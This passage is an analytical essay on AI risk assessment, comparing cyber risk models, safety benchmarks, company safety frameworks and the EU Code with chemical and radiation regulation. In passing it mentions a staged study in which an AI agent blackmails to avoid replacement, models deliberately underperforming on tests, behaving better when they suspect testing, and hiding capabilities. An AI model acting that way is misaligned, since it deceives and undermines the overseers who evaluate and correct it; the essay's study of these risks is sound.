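The choice between a tenfold band and a Bayesian network depends partly on what the estimate is for. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, uses Bayesian networks to explore limits on acceptable risk, with phishing as its case study. Other industries have such limits. For example, US aviation rules require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A band can show that a risk is a thousand times over a limit like that, but not that it is 20% under.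 Networks currently can't show that either. SaferAI's range for ransomware with 2025 AI is more than two tenfold bands wide.

### Steps that are not independent

Multiplying the average success rates of separate steps gives the success rate of the whole attack only if the steps are independent. One reason they might not be is that attackers differ in skill. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average rate is 50% at every step, so for a two-step attack the product is 25%. But 41% of attacks succeed, nearly all of them by skilled attackers. For nine steps, the product is 0.2% and the true rate is 19%, about a hundred times higher.

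SaferAI responds that its experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. In the two-step example, someone who has passed the first step is probably skilled and has an 82% chance of passing the second, and 50% × 82% gives the correct 41%. The calculation is sound if the experts make this adjustment. It is less clear that the baseline includes it, because the baseline relies partly on industry surveys that average over all kinds of attackers and victims. Small errors in the same direction also compound. If the experts underestimate each of nine probabilities by a tenth, the product is only 39% of what it should be.

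Murray and colleagues acknowledge two other dependencies. Their networks don't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks would presumably attract more people. Every scenario also relies on the benchmark scores, so if testers fail to bring out an AI's full ability, or the AI deliberately underperforms, all nine estimates will be too low, and averaging them won't correct the error.

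### What an average leaves out

A hundred incidents a year that cost $1 million each have the same expected cost, $100 million, as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single $100 billion disaster. An insurer could cover the hundred incidents out of premiums but might not survive the disaster. A company deciding whether to release an AI model has similar reasons to want to know which kind of risk it faces.

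SaferAI's ranges describe uncertainty about the average annual loss and exclude variation from one year to the next, so they don't show how likely an especially bad year is. The 95th percentile of $1.7 billion means the simulation gave a 5% chance that the *average* annual loss is higher than that, not that one year in 20 will be that bad. The team acknowledges that this approach probably underestimates the risk where a few extreme cases account for much of the damage. It recommends modeling such cases separately and notes that officials may prefer the probability that losses exceed a stated amount, as Halstead and Righetti estimated for worms.

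Looking only at disasters would also miss some of the harm. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that AI companies' safety policies typically focus on single large events, whereas cybercrime causes damage through many separate incidents.

### Attackers who change their plans

Criminals look for other victims when their targets improve their defenses, which benzene doesn't do when a factory installs better ventilation. Suppose gangs make 1,000 attempts a year on hospitals, succeed in 5% and cause $1 million in damage each time, or $50 million in all. If better defenses cut the success rate to 1% and everything else stays fixed, the damage falls to $10 million. But if the gangs switch to schools, where 4% of attempts succeed and each success causes the same damage, society still loses $40 million, so the defenses save $10 million instead of $40 million.

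If AI doubles the success rate of attacks, they become more profitable, and more gangs may start making them. If the number of attempts also doubles, the total damage quadruples.

Terrorism analysts had this argument years earlier, over a formula that multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence. In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that the three factors are correlated and that intelligent attackers adapt to what they learn about the defenses. The National Research Council, after reviewing the Department of Homeland Security's methods, concluded in 2010 that the formula was inadequate for calculating terrorism risk, for much the same reasons.

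A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued against SaferAI that attacks might multiply once they pay well, defenders would spend more once they lost enough, and governments might step in. The commenter thought it would be more accurate to describe the AI to experts and ask them to estimate the annual damage directly, because they could take all these changes into account.

Jakub Kryś, one of the SaferAI researchers, agreed that the biggest drawback of the estimates is probably that they are static. The team could add correlations between the factors, but experts would have to estimate those too, and might do it badly. Kryś was not convinced that asking experts for the total would work better. They often interpret even narrow questions differently, and with a broad one they may each have a different scenario in mind without anyone noticing. A total alone also doesn't show which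 defenses to improve.

The commenter replied that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the modelers combined the answers, and the method then hides that disagreement. The criticism is fair, and modelers could address it by asking experts for both the narrow answers and the total. A large gap between the experts' direct estimate and the calculated one would point to something missing from the calculation. Kryś would like to ask for both, but the team has lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

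Defenders also have AI, but SaferAI's estimates leave out any new defenses because the team expects attackers to adopt AI faster. GovAI thinks AI's net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial. If so, total losses could fall even though an accurate estimate of what attackers gain would suggest a rise.

### Checking forecasts against observed harm

A numerical forecast can at least be checked against actual losses. If a risk model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and losses stay level, Murray and colleagues would count that as significant evidence against the model.

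Ransomware is a good candidate for such a test. The baseline for small companies implies 10 × 200 × 0.064, or 128, successful attacks a year. If AI doubled that to 256, the increase would far exceed the chance variation of around 11, so a complete count would show within a year whether attacks had doubled. Sums of money are a worse measure because they fluctuate so much for other reasons. In the industry surveys that the SaferAI team used, one measure of the usual ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in a year, and another later fell by half.

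Nobody has a complete count of incidents, since victims often keep quiet and failed attempts mostly go unrecorded. Even with a complete count, a rise that matched the forecast could have another cause, because AI, defenses and policing all change at the same time. Comparing scenarios would help, because a general change in policing would be a less likely explanation if losses grew most in the scenarios where the forecast uplift was largest.

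Murray and colleagues suggest two other checks. One of their risk models predicts that the number of ransomware attacks per group will rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies should be able to see a rise that large. They also want to publish predictions of uplift trial results before the trials take place. Changes in policing can't affect those results.

The illustrative figure for companionship would be hard to confirm. Researchers could randomly assign daily users to a neutral chatbot or one of typical warmth, but they would need more than 40,000 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.8 percentage points in a pattern that about 23% of people show. Detecting the 4.3-point difference between warm and cold chatbots would take about 1,500 per group.

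Waiting to see whether an epidemic occurs is an unacceptable way to test a risk estimate, and it also wouldn't work. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%. A decade without one would therefore hardly favor the lower estimate over the higher. Researchers can check the steps leading up to the harm much sooner, as they did with the virologists' test and Active Site's trial.

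## Which steps AI safety work leaves out

Of the results described so far, only the cyber risk models go all the way from a hazard to an estimate of harm. The table compares them with three other results.

| Result | Hazard identification | Dose-response | Exposure | Risk characterization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staged blackmail | Yes, with control conditions | No | No | No |
| Rare-output forecasts | Yes, for harmful outputs | Yes, by number of queries | No, the forecaster has to supply the number of queries | Chance of a harmful output, but not of harm |
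| Companionship trials | Yes, for attachment | Yes, at five levels of warmth | Partly: the warmth of 100 models and participants' earlier use | No |
| Cyber risk models | Yes, from past attacks and benchmarks | Experts' estimates | Estimated numbers of attackers and attempts | Yes, in dollars a year |

A study can reasonably leave out a step. A toxicologist who tests a chemical on rats seldom measures how much of it people breathe, because someone else does. To turn the blackmail result into a risk estimate, someone would have to find out how many companies let an AI agent read and send email without approval, and how often such an agent receives information that it is about to be replaced. The cyber risk models have an entry in every column partly because experts, or an AI simulating experts, supplied numbers that nobody had measured.

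Reviews of benchmarks, research papers and company policies show how common such gaps are.

### Benchmarks without exposure

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. They searched the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, along with a preprint server, for titles and abstracts that contained "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "bias" or "adversarial". They then removed irrelevant papers by hand. Team members split up the benchmarks to classify them, and a second member checked each classification. After about 160 benchmarks, the team stopped finding new patterns, and it added 50 more to make sure. This method is a good way to find the range of existing practices, but it doesn't produce a random sample, and Yu and colleagues treat their counts as rough.

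A pass-fail rate is the main or only result in 166 of the benchmarks (79%). Only 36 distinguish more severe harms from less severe ones, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale, such as earlier research or an industry standard. Most of the benchmarks (81%) test for known kinds of risk with prepared triggers, and 68% use single exchanges instead of longer conversations.

Pass-fail rates can be a reasonable measure. Toxicologists also count animals with and without tumors, but they know what dose each animal received. A benchmark's failure rate depends on which prompts its designers wrote, and real users don't send those prompts in the same proportions.

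Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction that brings in exposure:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, using refusal rates from a benchmark and query shares from WildChat, a collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations.

| Subject of the request | Share the model did not refuse | Share of real queries | Expected number not refused per 100,000 queries |
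| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

(The last column follows the formula. The paper prints values equivalent to 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, which do not, and which reverse the order of the two.)

The model fails most often on violence, but far more people ask for sexual content, so about six times as many sexual requests as violent ones get through. Across categories, the failure rates differ by a factor of nine and the calibrated frequencies by a factor of about 800. The formula assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark requests. It also leaves out severity, though one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than hundreds of sexual ones.

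A second example, on how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress, also accounts for severity. In scenarios about a suicide attempt that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each scored below "good" in 12.5% of tests, on a scale for rating therapists. But Yu and colleagues put ChatGPT's reach among teenagers at 59% and Claude's at 3%, and they estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol's total potential for harm is about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5.

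A parent choosing a chatbot would care about the failure rates, but a regulator deciding which company to inspect first would care more about the totals. The factor of 14 is uncertain because it assumes that teenagers who use Claude are as likely to confide in it as teenagers who use ChatGPT are to confide in ChatGPT. Even so, most of the difference between the two totals comes from exposure, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

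### Few papers on systems in use

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for research on how AI behaves after release. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by people at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. Separately, they searched titles and abstracts for keywords related to high-risk uses and problems, such as "clinician", "persuasion" and "hallucination".

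Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' matched these keywords. Both are percentages of all the papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety, so they don't show how much safety research neglects deployment. A footnote gives a more relevant figure for papers on testing and evaluation, of which about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with systems in use, for example through user studies or live monitoring. The range is wide because two language models sorted the papers by title and abstract, and both left many unclassified.

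Keyword searches can put papers in the wrong category or miss papers that belong in it. A paper that tests a model on old hospital records would count as high-risk medical research even if no hospital used the model. A study of "emotional reliance" would not count as behavioral research, because that category's search terms were words like "addictive", "persuasive" and "sycophancy". The finding that no paper covered addiction or relationships with AI is therefore less certain than it looks.

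The gap has probably narrowed since March 2025, as OpenAI has since published figures on distressed users and Anthropic has published studies of disempowerment and agents' permissions. But these companies also hold the logs. Strauss and colleagues argue that they have commercial reasons not to publish bad news, and propose a tiered system in which academics would get samples, accredited auditors would get fuller data, and regulators could demand records.

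Without logs, outsiders often rely on incident reports. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) draws on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms. An initial screening kept 1,123 incidents from 2020 to 2026, but the paper describes its sample as publicly visible failures, not a census. The sample can therefore help with hazard identification but cannot supply an incident rate.

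### Company frameworks and capability thresholds

Benchmarks and papers are often meant only to contribute to a risk assessment. Companies have to decide whether to release a model, so one might expect their policies to cover more of the steps.

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for SaferAI, scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention it and 100% if its commitment was exemplary. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

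| Part of the framework | Median score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. They got 51% overall but only 28% for risk analysis. The second figure must be too low, because it equals OpenAI's own risk analysis score, and G42, another AI company, scored 90% on one criterion in that group where OpenAI scored 10%.

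The scores measure written commitments, so a company with good practices and a vague policy would score badly. SaferAI also based the criteria on its own earlier proposal, and it helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. A company that rejects numerical risk estimates on principle would lose points. But the researchers published their reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, and several of their findings depend little on how they weighted the criteria.

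No company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI set its limit for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither stated the probability at which such an event would become unacceptable. Meta described concrete attack scenarios, and xAI listed five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, but no company assigned probabilities to such scenarios.

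Exposure received even less attention. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for tracking conditions outside the model, such as attackers' skills and the falling cost of drawing out a model's abilities. Nine also scored 10% or less for monitoring released models for new kinds of risk.

Companies use capability thresholds instead of risk estimates. A company names a dangerous ability, tests whether a model has it, and applies stronger safeguards if it does. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself, for example, is a full generation of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Most companies' thresholds are vaguer, such as "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon. In the Red Book's terms, a capability threshold specifies a dose but not the response to it or the number of people exposed.

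The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic also let them take their competitors' safeguards into account. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, Anthropic's own model would add little risk. This resembles the comparison in an uplift trial, where the comparison group also has access to whatever is already available. But a trial measures how much difference the model makes, while Anthropic only predicted that the difference would be small. If every company reasoned this way, they could all weaken their safeguards together.

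Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI scored in February 2026, but reviews from that year still describe capability thresholds as the usual method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls them current best practice among the leading companies, but adds that companies apply them differently. Meta uses a threshold to decide when to stop development or withhold a model, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI use a series of thresholds, each with its own safeguards. Jackson and colleagues likewise find that the thresholds are largely qualitative or based on capabilities. These reviews are not fully independent of SaferAI's scoring, because Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI worked on the scoring and both reviews.

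### What the EU's Code requires

European rules require more. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers the most advanced general-purpose models, and its drafters expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies.

A company that signs the Code agrees to develop scenarios for each large-scale risk, model how the harm could occur, and estimate its probability and severity. It must also gather information from sources other than the AI model, such as records of past incidents, and monitor the AI model after release. Together, these duties touch on all four of the Red Book's steps.

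The Code doesn't specify how good the estimate must be. Companies must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods for modeling risk, but as Jackson and colleagues point out, the Code doesn't define the term, and experts disagree about which methods would qualify. An estimate can be a probability distribution, a single word such as "moderate", or a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high impact". Two companies could give the same labels to risks that differ a hundredfold.

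The rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable also rely on capabilities. For each risk, a company normally sets measurable tiers, which it must define by what the model can do. Adding risk estimates to the definition is optional. But the company must take its risk analysis into account, leave a safety margin, and justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable. A demanding regulator could use that last requirement to ask for a risk estimate. In their review, Ziosi and colleagues found that companies at the time often left out the safety margin.

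According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026), the European Commission has since August 2, 2026 been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections, but companies still partly set the criteria by which it judges them. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of choices such as when to stop testing. Britain has a similar problem. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps, the first being the need to define harms and acceptable risks. Ziosi and colleagues note that in US aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

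### When it makes sense to stop after the first step

The Red Book lets an agency stop after hazard identification and regulate, either as a policy choice or because a law requires it. The Delaney Clause, the 1958 ban on food additives that cause cancer, was such a law.

Defenders of capability thresholds can make a similar case for catastrophes without precedent. Stelling and colleagues criticize the frameworks but also explain why waiting for evidence may be a mistake. Aviation and other dangerous industries became safer by learning from accidents, but an epidemic started with the help of AI might be irreversible or worldwide. Models may also gain dangerous abilities before anyone has built adequate safeguards, and a model might hide what it can do. Collecting exposure data on attempts to start such an epidemic would mean letting potential attackers use the model first. For the same reason,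 the EU's Code endorses precaution where the data do not yet allow a complete assessment.

Thresholds also leave a company that wants to release a model less room to argue. In a risk estimate, it could choose favorable values for the number of attackers or their chance of success, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. A test that the model has clearly passed is harder to dispute. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can convey false precision, and the cyber risk models, whose ranges span a factor of 200, give some support to skeptics of such numbers.

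These are good reasons to act before an estimate is ready, but weaker reasons never to make one. Forecasters have estimated the risk of engineered epidemics despite having almost no past cases, and a company can take precautions while work on an estimate continues.

The comparison with the Delaney Clause is also imperfect, because the clause led to a ban. If nobody may sell an additive, the risk from eating it is close to zero whatever the dose-response curve looks like. A capability threshold more often leads to release with safeguards, which leaves some risk. The company then has to know whether that risk is acceptable, which hazard identification cannot establish. The comparison therefore supports a rule that forbids release, such as Meta's tripwire, better than one that allows release behind a filter.

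Another difference is that the Delaney Clause set the permitted amount at zero, so nobody had to choose a level. A zero limit would be unworkable for AI, because all five models that Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 times per request gave harmful answers to at least some requests. Companies have to set their thresholds above zero, and to justify a threshold they need at least a rough estimate of the risk at that level.

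### What the shortcut costs

A rule based only on hazard cannot rank hazards. If a model crosses a company's thresholds in both biology and hacking, the two results do not show which danger the next team of safety engineers should work on. Nor do such results show whether a model just below a threshold with 100 million users is a bigger problem than one just above it with a thousand. The international cancer classes have the same limitation. Jackson and colleagues say that current methods cannot support tasks such as comparing risks across systems and deciding where to concentrate testing.

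Such a rule also can't show how much a safeguard helps. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of dangerous requests, and each attempt is independent. Someone who asks once has a 10% chance of getting an answer, but an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance. A filter that blocks 99% would cut the attacker's chance to 18%. Either filter would satisfy a policy that merely requires "a filter". Stelling and colleagues found no company that scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for safeguards like these, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

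Even with a target, a company deciding whether to pay for the stronger filter or withhold the model altogether would need to know how many people try, how often each one tries, and what they could do with an answer. If 100 attackers each made 20 attempts, about 88 would get past the weaker filter and about 18 past the stronger one. With only one attacker, the stronger filter would still reduce the risk by the same proportion, but it would prevent less than one success on average.

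## Default assumptions where data are missing

To estimate how many attackers would get past a filter, a company needs numbers that nobody has measured. Chemical risk assessors have long had the same problem. The Red Book advised agencies to list the points where science cannot settle an inference, choose a rule (a default assumption) for each one in advance, and depart from that rule only when evidence justifies it.

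### Choosing the rule before the case

The National Research Council counted 25 open questions in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment. For example, assessors have to decide whether one positive animal study is enough evidence of a hazard, and whether to extrapolate from the best estimate or from a cautious upper limit. Scientists can defend more than one answer, and the answers often differ in how cautious they are. An agency that decides case by case can therefore pick cautious answers for chemicals it wants to regulate and lenient ones for the rest, which is harder to do under a rule written in advance.

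The committee thought that if agencies avoided the policy choice by reporting every plausible answer, the range of estimates would be too wide to be useful. If just ten of the choices each changed the result by a factor of two, the highest estimate would be about a thousand times the lowest.

The Red Book's second chapter compares two versions of a rule about benign tumors. The four agencies that published a joint approach in 1979 agreed to treat benign tumors in animals as evidence that a chemical causes cancer, unless "definitive evidence" showed that the chemical could not cause malignant ones. They didn't define "definitive evidence". OSHA's 1980 policy had the same default but specified what a company would need to overturn it. The requirements included at least two well-conducted, lifelong studies in each of two mammal species, and a qualified pathologist who had personally examined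 every tissue slide.

OSHA's version leaves less to argue about, but it could exclude good evidence of a kind that nobody foresaw. Dow Chemical made this complaint about the policy as a whole. A rule issued as a regulation binds both the agency and the companies, while the agency can drop a recommendation at any time. The FDA also used an intermediate form, which bound the agency until it formally withdrew the rule but let companies argue that the rule was wrong.

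A published default also gives researchers something to test. In 1973 the FDA proposed a mathematical model for extrapolating to low doses. Critics attacked the model, and agencies later moved away from it, partly because it had little basis in biology. The dispute helped bring about the experiment on 24,000 mice.

### Low doses of radiation

The choice of default strongly affects radiation rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its 1991 standards on the linear no-threshold model, in which cancer risk rises in a straight line from zero dose. Under this model, any reduction in dose prevents some harm, so the NRC requires nuclear operators to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when doses are already within the legal limits.

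On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate radiation limits" instead. The order also set a goal of quadrupling US nuclear capacity by 2050. The NRC published its proposal in July 2026. *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the agency found no alternative model with enough scientific support to use in regulation. The agency still proposed to drop ALARA and to require specific precautions at specific doses.

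The main annual limits would stay at 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for the public (the rem is a unit of radiation dose). The level for radioactive releases from a site would rise from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year. By the NRC's estimate, this raises the risk of a fatal cancer over 70 years from 0.04 to 0.09 per 100 people. Both figures fit a straight line with a slope of about 5 deaths per 10,000 people per rem:

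70 × 0.01 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.04%

70 × 0.025 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.09%

If a million people lived at the higher level instead of the lower one, the line would predict about 500 more deaths over 70 years, while a curve with a threshold above 0.025 rem a year would predict none. Probably far fewer than a million people receive such doses, so the line's estimate for the actual population would be smaller, but whether the estimate is zero would still depend on the assumed curve.

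The evidence currently favors the linear model. Two large, continuing studies of radiation workers have so far found that the risk of some cancers rises linearly with total dose, even at low doses, and nobody has established a threshold below which the risk disappears. Nuclear News also points out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave no source for its statement that cells may adapt to low doses. In 2021, the agency had rejected petitions to abandon the linear model.

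The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, objects that the NRC confirmed the science behind the model while weakening the rule. In the Red Book's terms, however, an agency may accept a risk estimate and still decide that reducing the risk further costs too much. The NRC expects its changes to save the industry about $9.53 million a year, which Amir Bahadori, a radiation safety specialist at Kansas State University, calls "quite small" compared with operating costs. Critics can dispute this tradeoff because the NRC published estimates of both the risk and the savings. Disputing it would have been harder if the agency had assumed a threshold and put the risk at zero.

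The proposal is not yet final. Public comments closed on August 31, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists February 17, 2027, as the date for the final rule. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, according to Fortune (2026).

### The EPA's retreat from IRIS

The EPA has changed who chooses the defaults. In 1985 it created the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which carries out the first two of the four steps and publishes values, such as benzene's unit risk, for the whole agency to use. ProPublica reports that the EPA deliberately kept IRIS separate from the offices that write regulations, and that the program has assessed more than 500 chemicals. By April 2026 the agency had moved most of the program's scientists to other work.

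That month, EPA deputy administrator Fotouhi told the agency's regulatory offices in a memo, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (2026), to make their own hazard and dose-response assessments and to review past decisions that relied on IRIS. The old IRIS values will stay online with a disclaimer. States that use them will have to decide whether to keep them or develop their own, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

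Fotouhi argues that choices such as the shape of the dose-response curve should depend on the law each office administers. The Red Book's committee had considered this argument and disagreed. It thought agencies could share one assessment and then apply their different legal standards when deciding what to do about the risk. It also warned that if two agencies used different defaults for the same chemical, critics could use one estimate to attack the other.

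Fotouhi also argues that IRIS stacked one cautious assumption on another, and the arithmetic gives this some support. Suppose an estimate is the product of five uncertain factors, and the assessor sets each at three times its best estimate. The product is then 3⁵, or 243 times the best estimate. If each factor independently has a 5% chance of being at least that high, and its uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product has a 5% chance of exceeding 3^√5, or about 12 times the best estimate. The stacked estimate is therefore about 20 times as high as it would be if it were only as cautious as each assumption behind it.

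The effect the memo documents is smaller. For ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilize medical equipment, the choice of model and the use of an upper limit together changed the value by a factor of up to five. Fotouhi also repeats the criticism that the IRIS value is at least 10,000 times below the level that occurs naturally in the body. If that value marks a one-in-a-million cancer risk and risk rises in proportion to dose, the natural level carries a risk of at least one in 100. That is high, but not obviously impossible, because cancer is common.

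ProPublica reports that Fotouhi was once a lawyer for a company that uses ethylene oxide. The EPA responds that he has met his ethics obligations and that any change to a standard must go through a public process. Two months before the memo, the head of the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, called for eliminating IRIS, according to Bloomberg Government's *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values* (2026).

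### Four defaults in AI assessments

AI assessors also fill gaps with assumptions, often without writing them down as rules. One is that a failure nobody saw in testing is too rare to matter. Any error from this assumption makes the risk look too low. When Angell and colleagues sampled the same requests repeatedly, they found many harmful answers that a single try had missed.

Assessors may also assume that attackers can get as much out of a model as the testers did. Attackers may get more, since they have longer to try, or they may get less. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people using AI scored lower on laboratory questions than the AI did alone.

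When a behavior has been seen only in staged scenarios, assessors can assume by default that it carries over to real use or that it doesn't. The first assumption exaggerates the risk if the scenario is contrived. The blackmail study, for example, used invented companies. The second understates the risk if models behave better when they suspect a test, as Claude Opus 4 seemed to.

Finally, a developer may assume that a new model resembles its predecessor. This can work well in ordinary chat, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.4. But in AISI's hacking exercises, it would have overstated the danger of Mythos 5.1 and understated that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

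An AI risk assessment that followed the Red Book would have a written rule for each data gap and a description of the evidence needed to set that rule aside. The margins in these examples are illustrative.

| Gap | Possible default | Evidence that would justify departing from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No failure in *n* test runs | Assume a failure rate of 3/*n* | A longer test, or a sampling method checked on that model |
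| Attackers may outdo testers | Act when the model can do tasks a quarter as long as those that would be dangerous | Records of how much more people got out of earlier models after release |
| Behavior seen only in a staged test | Apply the tested rate to real sessions with similar conditions, and report a range from a fifth of it to five times it | Rates measured in real use |
| A new version that nobody has tested | Assume it has its predecessor's failures, but give it no credit for tests its predecessor passed | The same tests on the new version |

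The second rule is a safety margin, like a toxicologist's safety factor. If a model would be dangerous once it could do hacking tasks that take people two hours, the company would act once it could do 30-minute ones. Companies could set the margin by comparing each older model's test result at release with the best result anyone got from it over the next year, then choosing a margin that would have covered, say, 95% of the cases. The fivefold range in the third rule would have covered most of OpenAI's predictions for ordinary chat, but unusual scenarios probably need a wider range.

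AI assessors can also combine cautious assumptions into an estimate that is far too high. Suppose testers look for 100 kinds of failure in 300 runs and find none. The first rule assigns each kind a rate of 1%, and these rates add up to an average of one failure per run, which is implausible when 300 runs had no failures. If the testers checked every run for all 100 kinds, they should apply the rule once, to the total, and assume that 1% of runs contain a failure of some kind.

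### Who sets the defaults

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026) argues that whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions, without making a political claim. The title refers to PFAS, which are long-lasting industrial chemicals. Around 1961, toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont realized that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers, and the company suppressed the evidence of harm. The essay warns that AI companies also hold much of the evidence about their products and have a financial interest in how people measure the risks. It adds that some harms may build up slowly, as when a hiring system keeps ranking certain candidates a little lower.

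The essay's two main examples are the radiation order and the EPA memo. The essay describes the order as telling the NRC to adopt threshold-based limits, but the text the NRC quotes only requires it to consider fixed limits. When the NRC looked for another model, it found none it could use, so a president's power over the default had limits. The EPA memo supports the argument better, because it gave the choice of defaults to different people before any particular value had changed. AI companies often have more control than either agency, since they may choose the test, the assumptions and the threshold for action themselves.

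To counter this, the essay recommends that public-interest researchers work on measurement methods and that decisions about acceptable risk be kept separate from the estimates. It also acknowledges that the comparison with chemicals has limits. The physics of radiation stays the same, whereas a small change to an AI model can alter how safe it is, so default assumptions about AI would need frequent revision. OSHA planned to review its cancer policy every three years, which would be far too slow for AI.

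### The objection that assessment causes delay

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts that the consumer advocate Ralph Nader called risk assessment "massive overcomplication and overabstraction." He thought the pursuit of better numbers could become a permanent excuse for not acting on obvious harms, and that risk assessment moved a political fight into a framework that only looked technical.

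The record on chemicals partly supports Nader. According to the National Research Council, OSHA completed only seven rule-making proceedings in nine years, and the FDA had not adopted its 1973 proposal on drug residues a decade later. Even Fotouhi, whose aims are very different from Nader's, complains that reconciling IRIS values with the needs of the regulatory offices has delayed health standards.

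But these delays have several causes. OSHA blamed its slow pace partly on having to reargue the same scientific questions for every chemical, which written defaults are supposed to prevent. Its own attempt to write defaults took three years and produced a record of more than 250,000 pages, and by 1983 it had not applied the resulting policy to any chemical. An assessment can also be held up after the science is finished. ProPublica reports that IRIS completed an assessment of PFNA, one of the PFAS chemicals, in April 2025, and that the administration has refused to publish it.

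In 1980, an industry group made a version of Nader's other complaint when it said that regulators and the public do not notice the value judgments built into a mathematical model. The Red Book's committee replied that every risk assessment contains policy choices, and that rules that clearly separate these choices from the science make them easier to see. The ethylene oxide dispute supports this reply. Because the assumptions were public, Fotouhi could attack the choice of model and the upper limit, and quantify their combined effect, without first having to find out what had been assumed.

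Written defaults can also reduce the incentive to delay, if they apply until someone produces better evidence. When the default is that a failure not seen in testing never happens, a company gains nothing by running more tests. If it had to assume a 1% failure rate after 300 clean runs, it would have a reason to run 3,000 to support a lower estimate.
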